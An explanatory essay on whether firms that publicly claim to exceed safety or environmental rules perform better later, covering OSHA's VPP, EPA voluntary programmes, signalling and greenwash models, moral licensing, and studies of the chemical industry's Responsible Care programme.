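# Do firms that claim to exceed safety rules behave better afterwards?

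## What is an over-compliance claim, and how can one test whether it predicts conduct?

Over-compliance means doing more than the law requires. For example, a factory might emit less than its permit allows, or an employer might fit a safety guard to a machine that no regulation covers. Firms sometimes do this without being asked, and Denicolo (2008) describes the practice as especially well documented for environmental and ethical standards. Many firms also publicize it. An over-compliance claim is a public statement, membership, certificate or pledge by which a firm says that it exceeds its legal requirements.

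Regulators, customers and neighbours can rarely watch a firm at work, so they are tempted to treat its claim to exceed safety rules as evidence, and sometimes they act on it. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) runs the Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP) to recognise worksites whose safety systems exceed its standards. It exempts those sites from routine inspections, according to GAO's *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), a review by the audit office of the US Congress. A similar temptation arises with the frontier safety frameworks that AI companies publish, which set out the risks a company tests for and what it will do when a system reaches a given threshold. Whether such trust is wise depends on the firm's conduct after the claim, as measured by its emissions, accidents, violations, security breaches or broken promises.

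An outsider may learn little even from a true claim, because the firm may be doing better than a lax limit requires, or exceeding the standard for one pollutant while breaking the law on another.

### What stands behind a claim

The weakest claims have no backing. Firms label products "carbon neutral" or "ocean-friendly", and Enriques, Romano and Tuch (2024) point out that consumers and investors often cannot tell whether the label is reliable. Economists call such qualities credence attributes because buyers cannot check them even after using the product.

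A pledge concerns the future, so outsiders can check whether the firm keeps it, provided it contains a number and a date. But a firm that pledges alone can also quietly change its mind, and Potoski and Prakash (2013), in *Green Clubs*, give this as one reason why outsiders may not believe unilateral declarations. The rules may be harder to change in a voluntary programme, which is a scheme run by a government, a trade association or a standards body, with goals that go beyond the law. How much membership means depends on what happens to members who shirk. Potoski and Prakash list outside audits, public disclosure and sanctions as ways to deal with shirking, and programmes differ in which of them they use. *Institutional design of ecolabels* (2020) compares the rules of 189 labels and finds the weakest rules among labels sponsored by industry and the strongest among those with independent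 sponsors. Darnall and Carmin (2005), in *Greener and cleaner?*, sorted US environmental programmes into four types of varying rigour and found that the public had little information to tell them apart.

Two further kinds of claim concern whether a firm meets a stated standard: self-attestation, in which the firm vouches for itself, and third-party certification, in which an outside auditor does. (A check by the buyer, which specialists call second-party attestation, falls between the two.) Washington Technology's *NIST Suggests Agencies Accept the Word of Software Producers Per Executive Order* (2022) reports that the US Defense Department set up a certification scheme for its contractors after concluding that self-attestation was an unreliable indicator of their security. The same article describes federal guidance that nonetheless recommended accepting software vendors' own word in most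 cases. The US standards agency NIST notes that outside auditors have no stake in the sale between firm and buyer but do have a financial interest in the assessment itself.

What the auditor certifies also matters. A management-system standard such as ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management, covers how a firm organises its work but sets no level of performance. Harrison reports in *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs* that audits of Canadian members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's own programme, checked only whether the elements of the management system were in place. A plant with high emissions can pass such an audit.

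There is some evidence that better-backed claims predict better conduct. Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008), a trade-press account of research by Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides on more than 30,000 firms, reports that non-members of voluntary environmental programmes performed 7.7% better than members, and 24% better than members of programmes in which firms monitored themselves. These figures compare groups of firms and do not show why the groups differed.

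### Who keeps the score

Testing a claim requires a record of what the firm did afterwards, and the firm itself often writes that record. Harrison compares industry's evaluations of its own programmes to students writing their own exam questions and then grading their answers. Often there is no record at all. She cites a 1997 European Commission study of 137 voluntary agreements, of which 118 did not require firms to report monitoring results and 47 did not require any monitoring.

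Data that firms must report by law are better, but still flawed. Much of the research on environmental claims relies on the Toxics Release Inventory, the US database to which plants must report their releases of listed chemicals. The plants prepare these reports themselves, with little oversight, and may estimate their releases instead of measuring them, so a fall from one year to the next may reflect only a new way of estimating. The choice of unit can also reverse a result. Harrison and a co-author found that the total weight of releases in Canada's equivalent inventory fell by 30% between 1993 and 1998, but that releases rose by 9% when they weighted each chemical by its toxicity.

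The injury rates that a firm reports can differ from those OSHA finds. VPP sites send OSHA their rates every year, and OSHA staff also review the rates during occasional site visits. GAO compared the two sets for a sample of sites and found discrepancies at 35% of those for which it had data. One site had reported a rate of zero, but OSHA's reviewers found 1.7 cases per 100 full-time workers.

A sound test therefore needs outcome data that the claimant does not control. In *The Performance of Voluntary Climate Programs*, Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih measured what members of two US climate programmes spent on fuel and electricity, using confidential census data that firms had no reason to distort for the programmes' benefit. Injuries can be measured through workers' compensation claims, which come from the insurance system rather than the safety log that OSHA requires the employer to keep.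 Regulators count violations and enforcement actions. For security breaches and broken promises, outsiders depend heavily on disclosure by the firm, journalists and chance.

### How much should a claim change one's mind?

A claim's predictive value is how much it should change an outsider's estimate of the firm's later conduct. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, defines this amount precisely.

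Suppose that 30% of the firms in an industry are good performers and that 80% of those make the claim. Take 1,000 firms. The 300 good ones include 240 claimants. If 60% of the other 700 also make the claim, that adds 420 claimants, so 240 out of 660 are good, or 36%. An outsider who would have guessed 30% before hearing the claim has learned very little. Now let only 20% of the others claim. They add 140 claimants, and 240 out of 380 are good, which is 63%. In symbols, with *q* for the share of other firms that make the claim:

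P(good | claim) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × *q*)

Good firms behave identically in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from *q*, the share of poor performers that make the same claim. At *q* = 80%, the claim is uninformative, and the estimated chance that a firm making it is good stays at 30%. At *q* = 90%, the estimate drops to 28%, so the claim is weak evidence that a firm is a poor performer. Silence is also informative, since 18% of the firms that make no claim are good when *q* is 60%, but only 10% are when *q* is 20%.

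Even at 63%, more than a third of claimants are not good performers, so a regulator who stopped inspecting claimants would excuse many bad firms.

### Better firms, or firms made better?

This arithmetic does not explain why claimants behave as they do. A gap between claimants and other firms can have two sources: a selection effect, which is a difference that existed before the claim, and a programme effect, which is a change in conduct caused by joining a programme or making a commitment. Someone who only wants a forecast can ignore the distinction, because it makes no difference to the forecast whether a firm was always careful or became careful through a programme. The distinction does matter to a government deciding whether to expand a programme. If careful firms join and joining changes nothing, pushing every firm to join will prevent no accidents, and membership will no longer help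 identify the careful firms.

A randomised experiment on employees, not firms, shows that choosing to join a programme can predict outcomes well even when the programme itself has no measurable effect. Jones, Molitor and Reif (2018), in *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*, found that a wellness programme had no significant effect in its first year on medical spending, health behaviour, productivity or self-reported health. But they also found signs that the programme could work as a screening device, saving an employer money by attracting and keeping people with lower medical costs.

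The same doubt applies to the VPP. OSHA's *Voluntary Protection Programs* reports that injury rates at 1,006 member sites in 2024 averaged 53% below those of their industries. Such a figure cannot show that the programme works, because sites need a below-average injury rate to join and to stay in. The economist David Levine explained this problem to Congress in his testimony, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012). He asks the reader to imagine that 100 firms with average injury rates all adopt the VPP's methods, and that the methods are useless. Two years later, some firms will have below-average injury rates by luck, and only those firms can join. The members will then show low injury rates and a decline since they adopted the methods, both by chance.

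If luck alone explained the low injury rates in Levine's example, the members' rates would drift back up after they joined, and membership would not predict lower rates later. It seems more likely that some sites are steadily safer than others, in which case membership will predict lower injury rates whether or not the VPP has any effect. The published averages do not distinguish these cases, and in 2009 GAO found that OSHA had never compared VPP sites with similar sites outside the programme.

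Conversely, a claim can change what firms do without identifying a cleaner group of firms. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched 33/50, a programme that asked firms to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by a third and then by half. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, compared 165 firms that joined with 160 that did not. Before the programme, the joiners released on average nearly eight times as much, weighted by toxicity, and 42% of them had recently faced an enforcement action under the Clean Air Act, against 10% of the rest. Much of this difference was due to size, since the joiners had about seven times as many employees and the two groups were not far apart per employee. Still, joining was not a sign of a clean firm. After adjusting for the kinds of firm that joined, Innes and Sam estimate that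 participation cut the joiners' emissions by more than 45% of their earlier level. However, Vidovic and Khanna argued in 2007 that the programme's apparent effect disappears after accounting for changes over time that affected all firms.

### Estimating what a programme changed

One can test whether a claim predicts conduct by comparing how claimants and other firms later behave, holding fixed what an outsider already knows, such as industry, size and past record. It is harder to estimate whether joining a programme changes a firm's conduct, because nobody can observe what a member would have done had it stayed out.

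The cleanest solution is random assignment. From 1996 to 2006, California's safety regulator randomly picked some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine and two colleagues compared 409 of them with 409 similar firms that the regulator had not picked, and found that inspections cut injuries by 9.4%. But firms choose their own memberships and pledges, so researchers studying those have to use substitutes for random assignment.

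One method is **comparison with matched firms**. For each member, the researcher looks for a non-member that resembled it before the programme began. When many traits matter, the researcher can combine them into a propensity score, the estimated probability that a firm with those traits would join. *The Pennsylvania Certified Safety Committee Program* (Liu, Burns and colleagues, 2008) used such scores to study firms that had earned an insurance discount by setting up a safety committee. It also compared members that followed the programme's rules well and members that followed them poorly, which helps check for decoupling, or adopting a policy on paper without changing daily practice. Matching works only on recorded traits. If members have more conscientious managers and the data don't capture this, the researcher will wrongly attribute the managers' effect to the programme.

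A **before-and-after comparison with a control group**, which economists call difference-in-differences, deals with part of that problem. Suppose members cut their emissions from 100 tonnes to 70 while similar non-members went from 90 to 75. Members cut 30 tonnes, but they would probably have cut 15 anyway, so the programme's estimated effect is 15 tonnes. Any fixed difference between the groups, including one in their managers, cancels out. The method assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the programme, which is false if firms join because they already have a cleaner process on order. The starting date also matters. More than a quarter of the reductions that the EPA reported for 33/50 took place before the programme began.

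A programme can also affect the control group, which distorts the comparison. Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton (2016), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs*, combined matching with difference-in-differences to study Ohio's Tox-Minus Initiative. In 2007 the state invited 100 of its largest emitters to set their own targets for reducing toxic releases, and 44 accepted. The invited plants cut their air emissions significantly whether or not they joined. Comparing only the plants that accepted with those that declined would have missed this. Matisoff (2015) argues more generally that standard evaluations may understate the effects of voluntary programmes, because they cannot detect benefits that spill over to non-members or changes in the norms of a whole industry.

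The last method, **instrumental variables**, needs something that makes firms more likely to join the programme and affects their conduct in no other way. For example, a regulator might choose half the firms in an industry by lottery and invite them to join. Say 50% of the invited firms join, and 10% of the others join anyway. The method compares all the invited firms with all the uninvited ones, whether or not they joined. If emissions fell by 4 percentage points more among the invited firms, the 40-point difference in joining must account for it, so joining cut emissions by 4 ÷ 0.4 = 10 points among the firms that joined because they were invited. The firms' own motives don't bias this comparison, because the invitations were random. Real instruments are scarce. Ohio's invitations would not have worked as one, since they went to the worst emitters and seem to have changed conduct even at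 plants that declined. Griffiths and colleagues considered the method but didn't use it, because a valid instrument is fairly difficult to obtain for voluntary programmes.

### Firms that look harder find more

All of these methods take the outcome figures as given, which can invalidate even a careful study. A fault enters the figures only if somebody notices it and writes it down. Suppose one firm has 10 faults and records 9 of them, while another has 20 and records 6. The first firm is safer, but its record shows 50% more faults. Levine reports that after OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping in the late 1980s, the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants more than doubled. This was presumably because plants recorded more of their injuries, not because the work had become twice as dangerous.

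If joining a programme makes a firm more watchful, its record may get worse even as its conduct improves. The bias can also run the other way, because a VPP site has to keep its recorded injury rate down to keep its status, which gives it a reason to record less. Membership can also bias regulators' counts by changing how often inspectors visit. VPP sites are exempt from routine inspections, and Innes and Sam estimate that by 1995, joining 33/50 had reduced inspections of a firm's plants by 26% or 37%, depending on the model. Inspectors who visit less often will tend to find fewer violations, even at a plant where nothing has changed.

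The best protection is an outcome that is recorded the same way however diligent the firm is and whether or not it belongs to the programme. Levine and his colleagues used workers' compensation claims for this reason. An inspection may push a firm to keep a fuller safety log, but it does not change the incentives for recording compensation claims.

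## Why would a firm advertise that it exceeds the rules?

How well a claim predicts a firm's later behavior depends on how many poor performers make it, and that depends on what they stand to gain. Different motives attract careful and careless firms. Motives also affect how a firm behaves after making the claim, because only some give it a reason to keep its standards up.

### When bad firms cannot afford the claim

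The most flattering explanation is that careful firms make the claim to set themselves apart from careless ones, which find it too expensive or too risky to imitate. Economists call this a costly signal of quality.

Suppose that a claim brings a firm benefits worth *V* if outsiders believe it, such as extra sales or a regulator's goodwill. Making it costs a good firm c(G) and a bad firm c(B), which is higher because the bad firm has more to fix or conceal. Outsiders expose a bad firm's claim with probability *p*, and exposure costs the firm a penalty *F*. On average, then, a bad firm gains V − c(B) − pF by claiming, and it stays out only if

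V < c(B) + pF

A good firm has nothing to expose, so it claims whenever *V* is greater than c(G).

Let *V* be 10, c(G) be 2 and c(B) be 4. If nobody checks, the good firm gains 8 by claiming and the bad firm gains 6, so both claim, even though the claim costs the bad firm twice as much. Now suppose outsiders expose one false claim in five, and the penalty is 40. The expected penalty is 0.2 × 40 = 8, so the bad firm would lose 2 by claiming and does not claim, while the good firm still gains 8. If outsiders exposed only one false claim in ten, the bad firm would gain 2 and would still claim. With a penalty of 40, the chance of exposure has to be above 15% to deter the bad firm.

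Without checks, outsiders may learn to discount the claim, which lowers *V*. Once *V* has fallen to 4, some bad firms stop making the claim. This makes the claim more believable again, so *V* stops falling and the remaining bad firms keep claiming. The good firms then gain much less from their honesty than they could have.

In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2008) argue that most codes of conduct and government voluntary programmes cost too little to work as signals, partly because regulators try so hard to attract members. The EPA advertised WasteWise, its waste-reduction programme, as free and flexible, and a firm could join just by filling in a short online form. Members of another EPA programme, Performance Track, received posters, press-release templates and other marketing help regardless of their results. In terms of the condition above, the EPA was lowering c(B)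 and raising *V*. Toffel and Short see more promise in a firm's disclosure of its own violations, which is costlier.

Where the condition holds, the firms that make the claim will be the better ones, mainly through a selection effect. The penalty can add a programme effect, because a good firm that let its standards slip would also risk exposure.

### Hiding behind an industry's label

A bad firm can reduce its risk of exposure by making the claim as part of a group. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe how this could happen in Responsible Care, a program that the US chemical industry's trade association created in 1989 and required its members to join. They distinguish two dangers. **Adverse selection** occurs when an association cannot keep bad firms out, so that they join to disguise their poor performance. This selection effect makes members worse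 than other firms before they join. **Moral hazard** occurs after firms join, when the association cannot observe and enforce what they do, so that they adopt the outward form of the standard and shirk the effort.

King and Lenox call the shared label a smoke screen. Without a common code, firms would respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could use those differences to tell which firms were serious. The code makes them look alike. It also works as a kind of insurance, since a member that has an accident can argue that it was following accepted practice. Facing less pressure, a member might even cut back its environmental work and pollute more than before. All this depends on outsiders being unable to measure each member's performance themselves.

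But an industry can also have an honest reason to act as a group. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and the share with an unfavourable one rose from 40% to 58%. Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another. The accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands, had damaged every chemical company's reputation. A careful company in this position suffers for its competitors' failures and gains if they improve. A company as large as DuPont may gain enough to justify leading the effort even if others contribute nothing.

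If members mainly want to protect a shared reputation, they have reason to press each other to improve. King and Lenox describe three ways this could work without formal penalties: embarrassing laggards in front of other chief executives, spreading new norms, and sharing methods that work. Members should then improve faster than non-members. If the methods spread to suppliers, customers and competitors, the whole industry should improve. If opportunism outweighs these pressures, members should improve more slowly than non-members.

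The membership list does not show which motive was stronger. In 1990 the members were disproportionately large, well known and focused on chemicals, which fits the idea that companies joined because the industry's bad name could hurt them most. They also tended to pollute more than their size and sector would predict, which fits the idea that they joined to shield themselves from scrutiny. But King and Lenox acknowledge that dirty firms may also join because they have the most to learn.

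### Heading off a law, or inviting one

Some firms exceed today's rules hoping to avoid stricter ones. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) note that consumers who want a new law have to spend time and money campaigning for it. Firms can deter the campaign by voluntarily cleaning up enough that the law's remaining benefits wouldn't justify the effort. Suppose a law would bring consumers benefits of 100, and a campaign sure to succeed would take time and money worth 30. If firms voluntarily provide benefits of slightly more than 70, the law would add less than 30, so consumers would have nothing to gain from campaigning, and the firms would avoid the rest of the law's requirements.

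On this explanation, the improvement is real. Maxwell and colleagues used membership of conservation groups as a proxy for the threat of regulation, and found that firms cut their toxic releases as membership increased. However, a firm with this motive will do only as much as it needs to, and it has little reason to continue once the threat has passed. To predict its conduct, an outsider would need to know how likely a new law still is. A government programme also does not always have such a threat behind it. Lyon (2000) suggests in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* that governments may turn to voluntary agreements as a weak substitute when political opposition blocks environmental taxes.

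Denicolò proposes nearly the opposite motive, in which a firm exceeds the rules to bring about a stricter law. In his model, a government would like to require a cleaner technology but fears that it is too expensive. One of two competing firms can use the technology more cheaply than the other. This efficient firm adopts it early to show the government that the cost is bearable. The government then requires both firms to use it, and the efficient firm gains because the law raises its rival's costs more than its own.

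The government can learn from early adoption only if it is less attractive to the firm when the technology is expensive. In one of Denicolò's numerical examples, the efficient firm can use the technology at no extra cost if it is cheap, and the law then raises the firm's profit by 56%. If the technology is expensive, adopting it alone cuts the firm's profit by 44% at first, and the law later raises it to 27% above its starting level. The firm would bluff by adopting early only if the period after the law counted for more than 1.65 times as much as the period before it. When the future matters that much, firms sometimes over-comply even though the technology is expensive, and the government may pass a law that does more harm than good.

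A firm that succeeds in getting its higher standard made law will probably keep to it, since it is now required to. But its early adoption was a sign of low costs, so outsiders should not infer that the firm is careful in other respects.

One way to tell these two motives apart is to see whether the firm supports a proposed stricter law. A firm that wants to head off regulation would prefer that the law not pass, while a firm of the kind Denicolò describes may lobby for it. The oil company Arco developed a cleaner petrol in the 1980s and asked California to base its 1996 standards on it, while the industry's association strongly opposed the new rules. In the mid-1980s, DuPont broke with other producers of chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer, and lobbied for tighter limits on them. It held patents on the substitutes and gained considerable market power when the limits came. The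 timing of a law is weaker evidence of motive, because firms that over-complied before it passed may have tried to prevent it and failed, or may have got a milder version than they would otherwise have faced.

### Earning lighter inspection

Firms may also volunteer because they hope for fewer inspections and enforcement actions. Innes and Sam list this among several motives for joining 33/50. It can be a fair exchange. Toffel and Short describe a 2006 model by Maxwell and Decker in which a regulator promises to inspect a firm less if it invests in monitoring itself. The firm invests, its compliance improves, and the regulator keeps its promise.

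In the model, the regulator can see exactly what the firm has invested. Toffel and Short object that a firm might set up monitoring procedures and not follow them, or might lack the competence to do the job. In that case, rewarding the firm with fewer inspections weakens the check that its claim's credibility depends on. The bad firm in the earlier example would lose 2 by claiming when the chance of exposure was 0.2. If inspectors are the ones who expose false claims, and membership halves their visits, the chance of exposure falls to 0.1 and the same firm gains 2 by joining. The promise of fewer inspections can therefore attract the firms that most need inspecting, unless the regulator checks them before granting it.

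### Why a threat of exposure can silence careful firms

Tougher scrutiny is not purely a gain when a firm can mislead people without lying, although the signalling condition implies that it is. According to a 2003 list of offenders, the cruise company Royal Caribbean presented its advanced wastewater treatment as a sign of its environmental progress, but had installed it on only 3 of its 26 ships. Those three sailed in Alaska, where the law was strictest.

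In *Greenwash*, Lyon and Maxwell (2011) define greenwash as this kind of selective disclosure, in which a firm reveals good news about its performance and withholds the bad. In their model, a firm has two activities, each of which succeeds with probability *r* and otherwise fails. The firm's manager learns each outcome with probability *θ* before reporting, and can stay silent about an outcome but cannot lie about it. If one activity succeeds and the other fails, the manager may be tempted to report only the success. An activist exposes this with probability *α* and inflicts a penalty *P*, so the expected penalty for greenwash is *αP*.

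If αP is zero, every firm with such a mixed record reports only its success. As αP rises, greenwash becomes rarer, and it disappears once αP is as large as the most a firm could gain by it, which is the difference in value between a success and a failure. Firms with mixed records then divide into two groups. Those with

r < 1 / (2 − θ)

disclose both outcomes, and those with a higher *r* disclose nothing at all.

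A firm with an 80% chance of success in each activity goes silent if its manager learns only half the outcomes in time, because the threshold is then 1/1.5, or 67%. Outsiders already expect the firm to do well and can believe that it doesn't know its results, so silence hurts it less than admitting a failure. If the manager learns 90% of the outcomes, the threshold rises to 91% and the firm discloses everything, because outsiders would now suspect a silent firm of hiding bad news. Penalties for greenwash therefore keep the public from hearing some good news about firms that perform well but know too little about their own results. Firms with poor reputations respond to the penalties by revealing more.

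For this reason, Lyon and Maxwell see outside scrutiny and internal management systems as complements. A system such as ISO 14001 should raise *θ* by helping a firm learn its environmental impact, which makes the firm's silence harder to excuse. In the model, a firm gains nothing by adopting such a system voluntarily, so governments have a reason to encourage adoption even if the system does not reduce pollution.

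Lyon and Maxwell cite stronger evidence for the firms that disclose more than for those that fall silent. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of oil in 1989, major oil companies on average doubled the space that their annual reports gave to environmental issues. Firms in environmentally sensitive industries were also more likely than others to respond to shareholder resolutions by disclosing information about their carbon emissions. The evidence for silence comes mainly from interviews in which many managers worried that promoting their good works would look self-serving.

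Firms in the model choose what to disclose but cannot change how they perform, so it offers no evidence on whether scrutiny improves conduct. It does complicate the use of Bayes' rule, because silence need not count against a firm when activists are watching closely. It may also help explain why some studies find that firms with worse toxic emissions disclose more about their environmental record, while others find that they disclose less.

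### Does doing good license doing harm?

The explanations so far assume that firms act out of calculation. Moral licensing is a psychological alternative, in which people feel freer to do something bad after doing something good. If firms behave this way, claiming to exceed the rules could itself make them behave worse, perhaps in an area the claim does not cover.

The idea began with experiments on individuals. In 2001, Monin and Miller reported that participants who had first chosen a Black applicant for one job were more likely to recommend a white applicant for another. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (2015) put the average effect at a modest 0.31 standard deviations. It found larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones, so journals may have favoured positive results.

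Later work has made licensing look less dependable. Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, repeated randomly chosen experiments from this literature online, with samples two and a half times as large. Licensing appeared in 73% of the original findings but only 8% of the repeated ones. Of the repeated findings, 20% showed the opposite, with good behaviour leading to more good behaviour, and 72% showed no effect.

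*Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (2025) offers a possible reason for such failures. It combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and corrected for publication bias. The licensing effect was 0.51 standard deviations when someone was observing the participants and disappeared when nobody was. Firms make their claims in public, so the result for observed behaviour may be more relevant to them, but it comes from individuals rather than firms.

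There is much less evidence about firms. Nealon, in a University of California press release, describes a 2013 study by Margaret Ormiston and Elaine Wong of 49 Fortune 500 companies. Companies that had taken more socially responsible actions later committed more irresponsible ones, roughly one for every five responsible actions. This tendency was stronger where the chief executive tried to project a moral image. However, the sample is small and included only companies whose chief executives had received a fair amount of press coverage. Companies that attract more attention may have more of both their good and bad deeds on record. The pattern would also arise if firms that expected trouble did good works as insurance, even if those works made no one feel more entitled to misbehave.

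A field experiment by List and Momeni gives better evidence of cause and effect, but about a different kind of misconduct. *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* reports that among more than 1,500 workers, 24% more shirked their main duties when the employer introduced a socially responsible initiative. According to Chicago Booth, these were gig workers whom the researchers had hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They were cheating their employer, so their position was very different from that of a plant manager who neglects a safety valve.

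Much of the remaining evidence for moral licensing in companies comes from scandals. *CSR, moral licensing and organizational misconduct*, a conceptual review, discusses Volkswagen, which publicized its efforts to make its cars greener before its misconduct came to light, and Enron, whose chief executive was a leading philanthropist. Cases chosen because they ended badly cannot show how often good works lead to misconduct, and in both cases the good works might equally have been a cover for it.

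## Did chemical firms that joined Responsible Care pollute less and have fewer accidents?

Responsible Care is a good test of these theories because US law made chemical plants, members or not, report their toxic releases and worst accidents, so researchers could compare members with other firms over many years. They found no sign that joining reduced pollution, and some evidence that it increased it. Members may have had fewer serious accidents than similar firms, but estimates of the difference vary widely.

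### What members promised

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, launched Responsible Care five years after Bhopal. Each member had to adopt ten guiding principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes covered pollution, process safety, workers' health, distribution, customers' handling of products, and relations with neighbours.

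King and Lenox explain that Responsible Care's codes set standards for firms' practices rather than their results. The pollution code called for continuing reductions in waste and releases but did not specify an amount. A firm could satisfy it by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices.

Each year, members assessed their own progress and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. They could move at their own pace as long as they reported some progress, and nobody outside the company had to check. The association's policy was to remove companies that persistently ignored the codes, but by 2000 it had not expelled any for doing so. One of its board members described its approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law restricts how far competitors can punish one another.

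The Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), an advocacy organisation, tested whether members kept a promise to make their environmental, health and safety policies public. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014) recount in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* that PIRG telephoned 192 member facilities in 1992 with nine questions about these policies. Only 58% responded, and only 17% of those answered every question. The association introduced reviews of members by industry peers in 1996, but when PIRG repeated the exercise in 1998, only 25% of facilities were willing and able to share the information the programme required.

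### Members polluted more and improved more slowly

King and Lenox studied about 1,500 chemical firms between 1987 and 1996, of which 130 belonged to the programme in 1990. For each year and narrow sector, they estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit, weighting each chemical by its toxicity. A plant's score was the gap between its actual emissions and this estimate. This adjusted for large plants emitting more than small ones and for some products being dirtier to make than others.

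Members started with worse scores than other firms, and their scores improved more slowly between 1990 and 1996. The difference in improvement was 0.045 points a year, about a ninth of the standard deviation of firms' yearly changes.

This second finding was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox used fixed effects, a method that compares each firm with itself at other times and so removes any lasting differences between firms. Chance could therefore plausibly explain the result. The estimated slowdown for firms grew to 0.070 points a year, but its margin of error nearly tripled. With fixed effects, only firms that joined or left during the period provide information about membership, and there were few of them. When King and Lenox analysed individual plants instead of firms, the estimate shrank from 0.021 to 0.009. The fixed-effects results are too imprecise to show whether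 joining slowed firms down, but they don't support the idea that it speeded them up.

The programme looks less successful when emissions trends are compared with those from before it began. Non-members cut their emissions about 11 percentage points a year faster after 1990 than before, while members cut theirs only about 2 points faster. This difference remained statistically significant with fixed effects. Members were still reducing their emissions, and the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the whole period. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped non-members improve by drawing public attention to them.

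Members may also have looked worse than they were. If they reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, they would have appeared to pollute more. They may have employed fewer workers for the same output, which would have made their plants appear to pollute more for their size, because King and Lenox measured size by workforce. Fixed effects should remove both distortions, but only if the distortions stayed constant over time.

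Gamper-Rabindran and Finger raise two further objections to King and Lenox's study in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* King and Lenox had to estimate the size of plants in earlier years partly from the plants' own reports of how their output had changed, which were unreliable. A plant whose output had fallen by 20% might report the ratio of new to old output correctly as 0.8, or wrongly as 8 or 80. King and Lenox's main comparison also did not correct for firms' reasons for joining. If firms joined because they found pollution hard to cut and wanted help, the programme would look less effective than it was.

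Gamper-Rabindran and Finger dealt with this second problem by using instrumental variables. A company joins as a whole, so conditions at one plant can bring all its others into the programme. Suppose that Dow Chemical comes under local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Dow will have to cut pollution there anyway, which makes joining cheaper. If it joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member too, although nothing about that plant has changed. Researchers can then use plants like the one in Louisiana to estimate the effect of membership separately from the reasons for joining.

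Their results, published in 2013, cover 3,278 plants belonging to 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so this increase would cancel about four years of progress. An earlier draft, which covered fewer plants, found an increase only under some assumptions. The exact figure is therefore less certain than the finding that membership did not reduce pollution.

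The method also assumes that pressure on one plant does not directly affect pollution at the company's other plants. If Dow used what it learned in New Jersey to clean up Louisiana, the estimate would make the programme look better than it was. If Dow moved its dirtiest production to Louisiana to escape the pressure, the programme would look worse. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tested whether their instruments gave consistent results, but such tests can miss a flaw that all the instruments share.

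Whatever the cause, a Responsible Care member's plant was likely to pollute more than others of its size and sector, and there was no reason to expect the gap to close.

### Fewer accidents, but how many fewer?

The evidence on accidents is more favourable. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) followed 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001. It counted accidents that killed at least one person or sent at least three to hospital, which employers had to report to OSHA. A related presentation by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, gives the accident rates behind these results, with 304 accidents in almost 24,000 plant-years (a plant-year is one plant observed for one year).

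| Comparison | Accidents per 100 plants a year, members | Accidents per 100 plants a year, without membership | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members and non-members, unadjusted | 1.59 | 1.12 | +0.47 |
| Matched plants | 1.59 | about 2.25 | −0.66 |
| Instrumental variables | 1.32 | 4.31 | −2.99 |

Before any adjustment, members had more accidents than non-members. But members' plants were not typical of the industry, so Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also matched them with non-members' plants that had similar recorded traits. In this comparison, members had 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year. That is a reduction of about 29% from the 2.25 in the table (members' actual rate of 1.59 plus 0.66). The instrumental-variables estimate is a reduction of 69.3%.

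The two estimates differ because matching cannot account for traits missing from the data. A company may join the programme because it knows its processes are more dangerous than its records suggest. Matching would then compare dangerous members with safer non-members and understate the benefit of joining. The instrumental-variables model is designed to correct for this. Its results suggest that the hidden traits that led firms to join also made accidents more likely, so its estimate of how much the programme reduced accidents is much larger.

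The instrument was the share of hazardous air pollutants in a firm's toxic releases. The law required firms to cut these pollutants anyway, so firms with a high share would have found the programme's pollution code less of a burden. The share should not affect accidents directly, because equipment that captures fumes before they leave the plant does not prevent falls or explosions.

There are several reasons to doubt the larger estimate. It is significant only at the 10% level, not the usual 5%. It also implies that without the programme, members' plants would have had nearly four times as many accidents as non-members' plants. Some of the model's figures are also inconsistent with each other. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran separately analysed accidents that involved process safety or violations related to the programme's codes, and the model implies that without the programme, members would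 have had 6.70 of these per 100 plants a year. But the model gives a rate of only 4.31 for all accidents, which include these.

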